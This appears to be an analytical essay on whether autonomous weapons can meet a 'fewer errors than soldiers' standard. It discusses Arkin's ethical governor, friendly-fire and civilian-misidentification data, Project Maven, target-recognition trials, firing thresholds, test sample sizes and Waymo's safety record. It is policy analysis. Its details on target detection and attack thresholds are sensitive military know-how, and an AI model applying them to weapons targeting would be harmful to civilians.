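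The study had no control group and did not follow individual soldiers, and the training may partly have taught soldiers which answers their leaders wanted. But the researchers point out that misconduct in Iraq usually increased as a deployment went on. They also found that combat intensity was the best predictor of misconduct, and that post-traumatic stress did not predict mistreatment after they controlled for combat. This fits Arkin's view that battle itself pushes people towards violations, though it also suggests that armies could prevent some violations by training and resting the units that fight most.

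If the improvement was real, it was larger than many technical upgrades could be expected to produce. A machine that halved the brigade's original rate of property damage would have brought it down to 6.8 percent, which is still higher than the brigade's own rate after an hour and a half of film clips and discussion.

Enemark raises a related objection. The benchmark measures machines against human frailty rather than against how much people could improve, so if soldiers behaved worse, the standard for machines would fall too. If an army accepted any weapon with at most half its soldiers' error rate, a weapon that errs 3 percent of the time would fail when soldiers err 4 percent of the time but pass if their rate rose to 8 percent.

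### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory also tried to show how a machine could follow the rules, with partial funding from the US Army Research Office. It wrote software called an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that controls the robot and the robot's weapons, and can block an attack. It works in six steps:

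1. The control software proposes an attack.
2. The governor converts sensor data and mission information into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
3. It checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. People set the threshold before the mission.
4. It checks a list of prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules for the mission. A single violation blocks the attack.
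5. It checks whether the mission's rules require an attack on this kind of target. If they don't, the robot holds its fire.
6. It searches the available weapons and release positions for the combination that should do the least harm while still destroying the target. If the expected harm is too great for the target's military importance, the governor blocks the attack.

For the last step, the designers rated military importance from 1 to 5. At level 1 the robot must not cause any collateral damage, at level 2 it may cause a low amount, and at level 5 a high amount. The designers made up both these limits and the figures for each weapon's effects for demonstration.

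They published two demonstrations, both in a computer simulation of a drone armed with missiles and 500-pound bombs. In the first, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside the permitted zone, but the governor blocked the attack because it classified the cemetery as a protected cultural site. In the second, a convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release position that spared both buildings, and permitted an attack that might kill the people in the taxi.

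These demonstrations tested whether the software applied its rules correctly to facts it already had, not whether a robot could establish those facts. The designers assumed that accurate identification would become possible, and in both scenarios the simulated drone had identified its target before the governor began.

The governor therefore cannot catch errors in identification. If a detector reports a tank with 95 percent certainty and the threshold is 90 percent, the governor goes on to check the rules for attacking tanks. It does the same even if such reports are right only 70 percent of the time, because it has no way to tell that the object is actually a tractor.

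In the taxi case, software can add up the expected deaths, but somebody has to decide how many are acceptable for a convoy. Enemark argues that human lives and military objectives have no common unit, so proportionality requires judgment rather than arithmetic. People do exercise judgment when they fill in the governor's table, but they do it before the mission and for whole categories, without knowing about this taxi.

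The design also relies on communication. The governor is supposed to draw on a military network for extra intelligence and warn an operator about possible violations. A drone that has lost its link would have only its own sensors and the maps it took off with, and those maps would not show that a building had become a field hospital that morning.

The governor is still useful, because its veto can also improve a weapon that a person controls. If an operator and a governor each wrongly approve 5 percent of unlawful attacks, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.25 percent would get past both. Better rule-checking software is therefore not in itself a reason to remove the operator. The combined error rate would be higher if the same blurred picture misled them both, and jamming would remove the operator's check altogether.

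Arkin called the work "baby-steps" and did not claim it was ready for use. When the technology writer Paul Hyman covered the project, Arkin did not know whether the Department of Defense meant to use it.

### Choosing the human baseline

Even if the data on the machine is good, someone has to decide which soldiers to compare it with. Imagine that average soldiers attack the wrong target in 4 percent of engagements, the best-trained soldiers in 1 percent, and a machine in 2 percent. The machine would make this mistake half as often as average soldiers but twice as often as the best-trained ones.

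The average soldier is the natural baseline if average soldiers would otherwise carry out the attack, because civilians would be safer with a machine that commits fewer violations than they do. But an army could make the test easier to pass by neglecting its training. Using the best-trained soldiers as the baseline removes that incentive, though they may not be available, for example when a country is drafting thousands of recruits and has too few elite units to cover the front.

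Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, thinks the right comparison is between people who use autonomous weapons and people who use ordinary ones, not between soldiers and machines. He argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that reliability is a property of a weapon used by a particular person for a particular task, not of the weapon alone. Even a rifle's chance of jamming depends on whether it is in a forest or a sandy desert, and a trained marine who keeps sand out of the mechanism will get better results than a novice.

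Wood's example is a fully autonomous attack on an enemy trench, with the weapon confined to the trench and active only for a short time. An artillery crew may shell the same trench without making a new judgment about each round, so he thinks sending in drones without direct oversight would arguably be acceptable too.

The comparison with artillery is reasonable if drones would replace shells. Drones may be more precise, so they could do less damage to whatever lies behind the trench even if they were no better at recognising people. But if drones would replace infantry, the baseline is a soldier who can see a wounded man or accept a surrender. The same drone could be better than shelling and worse than an infantry assault. The example also depends on the trench containing only enemy fighters when the drones arrive.

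Wood (2026) extends the argument to weapons that nobody can override after launch. He describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration to tell tanks from cars, but cannot tell tanks from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A competent crew would keep it away from construction sites, or use it in farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out.

Suppose a weapon attacks every bulldozer it meets. If a careful crew chooses times and places with an average of 0.02 bulldozers per mission, and a careless crew chooses ones with an average of 0.4, the careless crew will make 20 times as many false engagements per mission with the same weapon. A laboratory test of the weapon would not reveal this difference.

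Wood argues persuasively that a single reliability score is misleading. Under a trust standard, a weapon should be approved for stated tasks, conditions and levels of crew training. But this makes the standard harder to meet, because even five environments, four tasks and three levels of training make 60 combinations, and each may need its own evidence. Wood also assumes in his 2026 article that users act in good faith, but an army that wants to excuse a bad weapon could blame each failure on the crew.

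Another advantage of comparing whole forces is that it accounts for changes in how people fight once they have the weapon. The most important change may be in how often they attack.

### Half the error rate, ten times the use

Arkin's last step moves from fewer violations to fewer deaths. That works if "fewer" refers to the total, but a comparison of error rates measures violations per engagement. The total also depends on the number of engagements:

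false engagements = number of engagements × error rate

If soldiers carry out 100 engagements with a 4 percent error rate, they make 4 false engagements. A machine with half that error rate that carries out 1,000 engagements makes 20, or five times as many. The table gives the machine's total as a multiple of the soldiers' total.

| Machine's error rate | Same number of engagements | Twice as many | Ten times as many |
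|---|---|---|---|
| Half the soldiers' rate | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| A tenth | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| A hundredth | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

Use is likely to increase, because the military benefits Arkin lists include lower cost, faster engagement and longer endurance. One Ukrainian manufacturer hopes autonomy will multiply the country's small attack-drone forces by a hundred. If the number of attacks rose as much, the drones would need a hundredth of the pilots' error rate just to keep the total number of errors constant.

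People can speed up in the same way when software supplies the targets. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, cite a report that staff using Project Maven, an American targeting programme, could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Enemark warns that even if each incident caused less unjust harm, faster fighting could make wars escalate more easily and so increase violence overall.

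Supporters of autonomous weapons have two good replies. First, some mistakes kill fewer civilians than others. If the machine in the example carries a small charge and each of its mistakes kills a fifth as many civilians as a soldier's mistake with a heavier weapon, total civilian deaths are equal (0.5 × 10 × 0.2 = 1). Second, the additional attacks may achieve something. An army that destroys ten times as many legitimate targets might end the war sooner, and it would be odd to count only the civilian deaths.

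Both replies depend on facts about a particular war, so they cannot justify using error rates alone as the benchmark. People living near the front are exposed to the total harm, so an army could also set a limit on total expected civilian harm over a campaign and review the weapon if it reached that limit.

### Dignity and the Heller exchange

Some critics say no error rate would be low enough. They argue that the decision to kill a person must be made by someone who understands what a life is worth and bears the moral weight of ending it. A machine cannot understand this, they say, so it must not have the power to choose whom to kill. Philosophers call such arguments deontological because they rest on duties rather than outcomes. The arguments apply to killing enemy soldiers as well as civilians.

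The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller attacked these arguments in a 2023 article, *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He argues that the machine does not decide anything in a human sense, because people program it and choose what kinds of target it will attack. He also points to older weapons and tactics that leave a similar distance between a person's intention and the victim, such as the American CAPTOR torpedo mine and "reconnaissance by fire", in which troops shoot at a place without knowing who is there. His most serious objection is that a duty-based ban would apply even if autonomous weapons reduced civilian deaths.

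Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, who work on the ethics of war, replied in the same journal that the critics never assumed people in war are good. The laws of war presuppose human agents, including flawed ones, and Schwarz and Renic doubt machines can fit into such a system. They consider CAPTOR a poor comparison because newer weapons would use AI to identify targets from a much broader set of characteristics. They also argue that a soldier who fires blindly still understands what it means to kill and can take responsibility for it.

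But so does a commander who launches an autonomous weapon. To separate the two cases, critics have to require that someone understands and decides at the moment of the attack, or with the particular victim in mind. Much artillery fire and bombing fails the second requirement. Critics could object to those attacks too, but then they would be objecting to a large part of modern warfare rather than to autonomy.

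A narrower version is more plausible. A drone that searches for people sorts them by appearance and attacks those who match, while a shell does not pick anyone out. Someone could reasonably find being sorted this way degrading in a way that shelling is not. This version would count against anti-personnel drones but not against guns that shoot down missiles, because missiles have nobody aboard.

Even then, Heller's question about casualties remains. If soldiers would kill four civilians in a village by mistake and machines would kill two, a ban on grounds of dignity accepts two more deaths, and the villagers might not agree that this respects them. Robert Sparrow, who has debated these questions with Arkin, concludes in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the theoretical basis for calling the weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes maintained, but still strong enough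 to support a prohibition. The separate worry that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a machine's crimes belongs mainly to the legal debate.

The empirical half of Heller's argument is less secure. He writes that "humans are the problem, not the solution" in obeying the laws of war, and lists biases that distort people's judgment, such as overconfidence and confirmation bias. Schwarz and Renic accept that people have these faults, but object that he compares real soldiers with an ideal machine. They call the belief that machines will one day do better "an article of faith".

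Heller argues that identifying combatants and recognising surrender involve little more than recognising objects. Against this kind of claim, Enemark argues that detecting a rifle does not show who is carrying it or why. As evidence that machines can recognise weapons, Heller cites a product that identifies them with "nearly 95% certainty". Schwarz and Renic traced the figure to a promotional video for a system for finding concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels.

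Even if the figure is accurate, such a system would have the same problem with unarmed people that Patriot had with friendly aircraft. In a crowd of 1,000 with ten armed fighters, a system that classified 95 percent of each group correctly would flag about 50 unarmed people as fighters, but only nine or ten actual fighters.

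## How often soldiers and machines misidentify targets

Applying Arkin's benchmark requires two error rates, one for soldiers and one for machines doing the same task. Armies have counted their own mistakes in several wars, and engineers have tested recognition software on thousands of images. The results are hard to compare, partly because the wartime figures rarely include how many times soldiers had to identify a target.

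### Friendly fire

For decades, military writers assumed that friendly fire caused about 2 percent of casualties. After the 1991 Gulf War, a congressional committee asked for a study, and the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993) concluded that 2 percent was far too low. The table gives American figures from campaigns with unusually good records. The 2003 row comes from analyst Larry Lewis's 2018 report for CNA, a research organisation that studies military operations. That row counts casualties, while the others count deaths.

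| Campaign | Number examined | From friendly fire | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 99 | 13 | 13% |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 392 | 60 | 15% |
| Vietnam, 1967–68 | 500 | at least 51 | at least 10% |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 146 | 35 | 24% |
| Iraq, 2003 | 109 | 19 | 17% |

The Vietnam figure is a minimum because it includes only four types of weapon that almost certainly belonged to American or allied troops.

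Investigators often find friendly fire only when it leaves physical evidence. In the Second World War, each American warship carried some shells with its own colour of dye, so gunners could tell their splashes apart. After a night battle off Guadalcanal, the crew of the cruiser Atlanta found 19 hits stained with the green dye of another American cruiser. Counts can also change under public pressure. In 2007 the Marine Corps raised its count of friendly fire incidents since 2001 from two to 23, according to StrategyPage's *Morale* (2007).

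Even when it is accurate, the share of deaths caused by friendly fire does not measure how often soldiers misidentify targets, because it also depends on how many people die from other causes. In the Gulf War, friendly fire caused 35 of the 146 deaths, or 24 percent. If other causes had killed ten times as many Americans, those 35 deaths would have been 3 percent of the total. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how often American crews saw a friendly vehicle and correctly held their fire, which nobody counted.

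Many of these deaths also had little to do with recognising a target. The US Army examined 58 incidents of direct fire from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, and blamed misidentification for 26 percent and poor coordination for 45 percent. Artillery crews may also shell the wrong position without ever seeing who is there. Supporting fire from aircraft and artillery caused almost 75 percent of friendly-fire incidents in earlier twentieth-century wars, according to the Center for Army Lessons Learned.

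### Mock battles and shooting experiments

Mock battles at the US Army's National Training Center in California come closer to a controlled trial. The units' guns fire coded laser pulses, detectors on soldiers and vehicles register the hits, and computers record who shot whom.

A RAND study of 83 battalion-sized battles found 18 cases in which vehicles hit their own side. Nine could have been prevented if the shooter had known where a neighbouring unit was, and another six if the shooter had known the positions of individual vehicles. The other three happened so close to the enemy that only an identification device could have reliably prevented them. Friendly direct fire accounted for at least 1 percent of the visiting units' vehicle losses.

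In the artillery data, about 3.6 percent of fire missions hit friendly forces. Only about a third of missions hit anything, so an army could truthfully give its rate of hitting friendly forces as either 3.6 percent of all missions or roughly one in ten of the missions that hit something.

The Office of Technology Assessment warns that these battles may understate friendly fire. Lasers do not penetrate dust, so they can fail to register hits in the dusty conditions where mistakes are more likely. The centre's highly skilled resident opposing force also inflated the visitors' losses, which made friendly fire a smaller share of them.

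Psychologists have more control in shoot-or-hold experiments, where they set the image, the time limit and the mix of targets. A participant sees a figure holding either a gun or a harmless object and has about a second to decide whether to shoot. But many of these experiments study police officers and racial bias using clear pictures at close range, so their error rates are a poor guide to how often a soldier mistakes a tractor for a tank two kilometres away.

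### Civilians mistaken for fighters

Lewis found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. The military had assumed that civilians died mainly because they were near a real target. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) says early efforts to protect civilians failed because of this faulty assumption. CNA's analysts, who have studied about 2,000 incidents in several wars, distinguish misperception, in which soldiers mistake a civilian's appearance or behaviour for a threat, from misassociation, in which they attach correct information about a fighter to the wrong person or vehicle.

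Soldiers misidentified a target in Kunar province on 15 May 2011. From an observation post, they saw people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. The enemy had attacked the soldiers every day of the previous week. Nobody on the ridge wore a woman's headscarf, and one person seemed to have a weapon slung over their back. The commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four other people aged between 6 and 17. The group had been cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves.

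In Uruzgan province in February 2010, a Predator drone crew watched a convoy for about three and a half hours. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped for the passengers to pray, and ended up about 12 kilometres from the American troops they were supposedly about to attack. Image analysts at another site told the drone crew that the group included children, but the troops on the ground never heard this. Helicopters fired on the convoy, causing 23 civilian casualties, and stopped when the pilots saw brightly coloured clothing of the kind Afghan women wear.

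A better image detector would not necessarily have prevented this attack, because the analysts had already recognised the children. The pilots' ability to stop probably saved lives. A drone that nobody could recall would have needed software that could detect the clothing and interpret it correctly. People can still see what they expect to see even when they have ample time. Investigators cited confirmation bias after an American strike killed ten Afghan civilians in 2021 (Mahshie, 2021, *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*).

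"About half" is again a share of the harm, not of all strikes. If one strike in 100 harms civilians and misidentification accounts for half of those strikes, soldiers misidentify civilians in 0.5 percent of all strikes. If one strike in ten harms civilians, the rate is 5 percent.

Lewis and Ilachinski calculate a rate of civilian harm by dividing the number of strikes that harmed civilians by the total number. CNA monitored such rates every month for the international force in Afghanistan, so the force's headquarters had them. Outsiders have much weaker data. The United States reported 26,227 airstrikes in Afghanistan between 2014 and 2021, but according to Small Wars Journal, the public database missed at least 456 in 2016 alone, and nobody has adequately assessed which strikes harmed civilians.

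### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis defence system had tracked the airliner correctly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the Navy's investigators found that the crew had misinterpreted the data on the plane's altitude, speed and bearing.

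Soon after the shootdown, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that the aircraft had been descending towards the ship at 520 miles per hour, at 7,500 feet. The recorded data reportedly showed it climbing at about 400 miles per hour, at 12,000 feet, according to Time's *Blaming men not machines*. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending* reports that radars on two nearby frigates also showed it flying level or climbing.

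The investigators blamed the stress of combat. *The Vicennes incident* examines another possibility, that someone confused the airliner's computer-assigned track number with another aircraft's. A sailor who used the wrong track number to ask for the airliner's altitude could get an accurate reading for the other aircraft.

This is probably the best single case for automation, because software that took the altitude directly from its own radar would not have misread a display. But it might still have fired. Crowe said that even if the crew had not also mistakenly reported a military identification signal, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified, assumed hostile". The captain already had permission to fire when an operator reported the descent, 20 to 30 seconds before the launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crowe was defending the crew,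 but his point about the rule is sound. A machine told to treat unidentified aircraft as hostile could measure an airliner's flight accurately and still shoot it down. In 2003 the Patriot computer made the mistake instead, misclassifying a friendly aircraft, and the crew believed it.

### Project Maven

The US Department of Defense launched Project Maven in 2017 to help analyse drone video. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the project's software could reportedly identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week into combat trials.

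By 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was using Project Maven's software on satellite images. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise in which the software picked out a decommissioned tank, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Press accounts in 2024 reported that the corps' analysts identified tanks correctly about 84 percent of the time and the software about 60 percent, or less in snow.

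Those two percentages could mean the share of tanks that each found or the share of their tank reports that were right. An analyst who found 84 percent of tanks but reported many tractors as tanks might be more dangerous than software that found 60 percent and made no such mistakes.

The software's accuracy also depended heavily on where the Army used it. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle rather than dusty ground. The models also performed poorly with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

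These figures describe an earlier generation of software. Maven now includes large language models, which raised its capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, according to GZERO Media (2026). Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that models can now do some military and intelligence tasks that previously required scarce experts. The company's tests included finding people from fragmentary information. Analysts may therefore no longer outperform software, but neither Maven's capacity nor these test results show how often Maven picks the wrong target.

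### Recognition trials in 2025 and 2026

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested freely available detectors on military footage that could not have been in their training data. The footage, some of it filmed in snow, came from France and Norway and contained 10,683 labelled people and vehicles.

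The researchers scored the models by average precision. As they work down a detector's boxes from the most confident to the least, they find more of the real objects but usually more false detections too. Average precision summarises the share of boxes that are correct along the way, and a perfect detector scores 100 percent.

The best model scored 29 percent. YOLOv8, the free detector used in much of the software in Ukrainian drones, scored at most 24 percent overall and 18 percent on images taken from the air. Under a stricter scoring rule, no model reached 10 percent on small objects seen from the air, which is how a distant vehicle appears on an approaching drone's camera.

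A score of 29 percent does not mean that 71 percent of attacks would hit the wrong thing. For example, the scoring penalised some boxes for leaving out a tank's gun barrel, which would hardly matter in an attack. The models were also not trained on the military footage, whereas Ukrainian developers have an enormous stock of such footage. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military footage is still crucial.

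A more serious limitation for judging distinction is that the researchers merged tanks, military trucks, cars and buses into a single "vehicle" class, so mistaking a tank for a bus did not lower a model's score.

Radar trials produce much higher scores. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of software that recognises targets in radar images, finds that scores on the standard test sets have little room left to rise. The best-known set, MSTAR, contains images of tanks, other military vehicles and a bulldozer. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) tested a model that combines language and vision on 2,778 of these images and reported 98 percent accuracy.

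The MSTAR test is easier than it sounds. Serial numbers show that the model was tested on the same individual vehicles it was trained on. The main difference was the radar's viewing angle, which was 17 degrees in the training images and 15 in the test images. The model also only had to name which of 11 known objects an image showed, so the test did not measure how often it would mistakenly report a tank in an ordinary farmyard.

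Target-recognition software is less accurate when its training images differ more from the images it is tested on. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes software trained on simulated radar images and tested on real ones. Accuracy was 81 percent with one simulator and 86 percent with another, and training on images from both added about 1.6 percentage points. The software mistook 20 percent of T-72 tanks for T-62s but identified 99 percent of bulldozer images correctly. Counting the two tanks as one class raised accuracy to 92 percent without changing the software.

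Whether that adjustment is fair depends on who uses the tanks. Confusing a T-72 with a T-62 does no harm if the enemy uses both, but it could kill allies if they use one of the two models. The bulldozer result matters more for civilians, since Wood's example of a weapon that needs a careful crew was one that mistook bulldozers for tanks and attacked them.

### Accuracy and the firing threshold

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct, so a missed tank lowers it as much as an attack on a family car. Suppose a drone searching for tanks examines 50 tanks and 950 civilian vehicles. The table shows how its results might change with the confidence threshold for attacking.

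| Threshold | Tanks attacked | Tanks missed | Civilian vehicles attacked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 48 | 2 | 95 | 90.3% |
| Medium | 40 | 10 | 19 | 97.1% |
| High | 25 | 25 | 1 | 97.4% |
| Never attack | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95.0% |

A drone with a medium threshold has almost the same accuracy as one with a high threshold, but it attacks 19 times as many civilian vehicles. A drone that never attacks is more accurate than one with a low threshold, because most of the vehicles are civilian.

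Choosing between thresholds requires deciding how bad each mistake is. Suppose a missed tank counts as 1 unit of harm and an attack on a civilian vehicle counts as *c* units. The total harm is 10 + 19*c* at the medium threshold and 25 + *c* at the high one, so the high threshold is better whenever *c* is more than about 0.83. Keeping the drone at home results in 50 units of harm, so if an attack on a civilian vehicle is worse than missing 25 tanks, launching is not justified even at the high threshold.

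Anyone who sets a threshold trades lives against tanks, whether or not they write down a value for *c*. This is true even if the two have no common unit, as Enemark would object. The comparison is slightly easier with friendly fire, where both mistakes can get soldiers killed. The Office of Technology Assessment argues that stricter rules reduce friendly-fire losses at first, but that very strict rules let the enemy kill more soldiers than the rules save.

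A false alarm does much less harm if a person checks it. *Human-in-the-Loop Signature Bootstrapping for UAV Hyperspectral PFM-1 Mine Detection* (2026) compared methods of finding seven targets in drone images. With the best method, a person had to review nine candidates to find all seven. Two other methods required 22 and 38, and variants of a fourth required thousands. A mine-clearance team could review 38 candidates with modest effort, but a weapon that attacked all 38 would do a great deal of unnecessary damage.

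The threshold can also affect how well people check the matches. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), people reviewed matches from four commercial face-recognition programs and were worse at detecting errors at settings that allowed more false matches. An army therefore can't assume its analysts will catch the same share of mistakes after it lowers the threshold.

People have thresholds too, and these shift with fear, orders and expectations. The soldiers in Kunar would probably have wanted more evidence if nobody had attacked them that week. A fair comparison would set the machine's threshold so that it attacks as many real targets as the soldiers do, and then count false engagements. If soldiers attacked 40 of the 50 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles, the drone would do worse at its medium threshold, where it attacks 19 civilian vehicles. Its manufacturer could still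 advertise that it attacks 48 tanks and makes only one false engagement, although the first figure comes from the low threshold and the second from the high one.

### Comparisons nobody has published

The existing evidence does not support this kind of comparison because the soldiers and detectors had different information and options. Soldiers in Afghanistan had video, radio reports and memories of earlier attacks, and they could wait or move closer before deciding. The detectors in the European trial had to give each answer from a single frame.

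Accuracy also depends heavily on how much time people have to check a target. An analyst who is accurate in an exercise may be much less accurate in a war. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. Shoker and Dorsey argue that armies should test the whole system, including the software, its operators, the command structure and the pace of work, under the conditions in which it will be used. They describe the public evidence that AI systems reduce civilian casualties as poor and contested.

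No government appears to have published any of the following:

- A trial in which soldiers and current software judge the same battlefield images in the same time, with separate counts of missed targets and false engagements.
- A comparison of how well each tells civilians from fighters when the civilians carry tools or drive the same trucks as the army.
- A field trial of a weapon on its own against a crew with a working link, under the same jamming and with the same freedom to hold fire.
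- False engagements per attack in war for similar units with and without autonomous weapons.

Lewis recommended in 2018 that states compare the rates of mistaken attacks by autonomous and other weapons. He suggested that if autonomous weapons had a lower rate, using them might count as a feasible precaution under the law of war.

Some of the equipment needed to compare soldiers' and machines' errors already exists. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) reports that the US Army tested robots of this kind at Fort Knox in October 2026. The Army could put them through the same laser-scored mock battles as its soldiers, add civilian vehicles and people trying to surrender, and publish every wrong shot by soldiers or robots.

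## Proving a low error rate: test numbers and the comparison with self-driving cars

An army that tested its robots in mock battles full of civilian vehicles would have to decide how many trials to run before trusting the results. That number depends mainly on how rare the mistakes are supposed to be.

Suppose that a weapon wrongly attacks with probability *p* each time it meets something it should leave alone, and that the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through *n* trials without a mistake is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who want 95 percent confidence that the true error rate is below *p* need a test that a weapon with exactly that error rate would pass only 5 percent of the time:

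(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

When *p* is small, the number of mistake-free trials needed is roughly 3/*p*, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. For an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the exact number is 2,995. If the weapon makes one mistake, the testers need about 4,740 trials to reach the same conclusion.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials with no mistakes | With one mistake | With two mistakes |
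|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

The Ukrainian trial of September 2026 gave each drone team up to three attempts. Even if a team hit the target all three times, the true miss rate could still be as high as 63 percent.

Each trial also has to give the weapon a chance to make the mistake in question. Thousands of runs against tanks don't show how often it would attack tractors. Testers also need some runs against real targets, since a weapon that never fired would otherwise pass. They can avoid using up thousands of missiles by carrying the seeker and its computer on an ordinary aircraft and recording when the weapon would have attacked.

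To have a good chance of passing, a weapon must be much better than the standard. One with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000 would get through 2,995 trials without a mistake only 22 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would do so 74 percent of the time. A manufacturer whose weapon fails may therefore want to try again. But a weapon with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, so a buyer needs to know about every attempt.

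### Comparing a machine with soldiers

A comparative standard needs trials of people too. If soldiers err at rate *p*₁ and the machine at rate *p*₂, the number of trials that each needs is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5 percent chance of finding a difference in either direction when there is none. The 0.84 sets the test's power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at 80 percent.

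If soldiers attack the wrong thing 1 percent of the time and the machine does so 0.5 percent of the time, testers need about 4,700 trials of each to detect the difference. They would expect about 47 mistakes from the soldiers and 23 or 24 from the machine. A larger gap takes far fewer trials to detect. If the machine erred 0.1 percent of the time, roughly 1,000 trials of each would be enough, but at 0.9 percent, testers would need about 148,000 of each.

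A rich army that tests one weapon for one task could reach these numbers. Reaching them would be much harder if the army needed separate results for snow, forest and city streets, as Wood's view of reliability implies it does.

### What self-driving cars have shown

Self-driving cars are a rare case in which researchers have compared a machine with a human baseline in everyday use. In 2016 this looked almost impossible. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied the first formula above to the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show that it was no worse than human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

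Showing that self-driving cars were 20 percent less deadly than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles of driving, or roughly 500 years. Injuries are more common than deaths, so showing a 20 percent lower injury rate would take 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish the cars' safety before companies put them on sale.

Waymo, the American robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, has since driven far more miles than any test fleet of 2016, and its improvement over human drivers appears to be much larger than 20 percent. By a similar calculation, demonstrating an 80 percent reduction in injuries would take only about 8 million miles.

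The latest peer-reviewed comparison is by Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody in the driver's seat. Crashes that caused injuries, serious injuries or airbag deployments were all significantly rarer than among human drivers in the same places. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96 percent rarer (margin of error 87 to 99 percent). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common than among human drivers.

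The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, provides a more independent check. In its study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22 percent met that standard, including 64 crashes that involved driverless Waymo cars. The table compares their result with Kusano's and with Waymo's running count to June 2026.

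| Source | Driverless miles | Outcome | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues | about 50 million | Crashes a person would report to the police | 68% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer |

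The evidence on injuries is strong, because different methods agree on the direction of the effect and chance is an unlikely explanation. But Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to draw a statistical conclusion about fatal crashes. Its mileage has almost reached the 275 million miles estimated as necessary in 2016, but that estimate assumed no deaths. With one death, the requirement would be about 435 million miles.

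### Which drivers to compare with

Even with so many miles, people disagree about the human baseline. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues at IIHS use. Much of the gap probably comes from how each defines the comparison, and both definitions are defensible. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues used police-reported crashes from a much wider area that includes Oakland.

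The comparison is further complicated because about half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that in crashes of several companies' driverless cars, empty cars explained about 42 percent of the apparent difference from human drivers in the share of crashes that injured someone. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by 82 percent, as much as injury crashes. This is convincing evidence that the cars have fewer hard crashes, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction in injuries is due to better driving.

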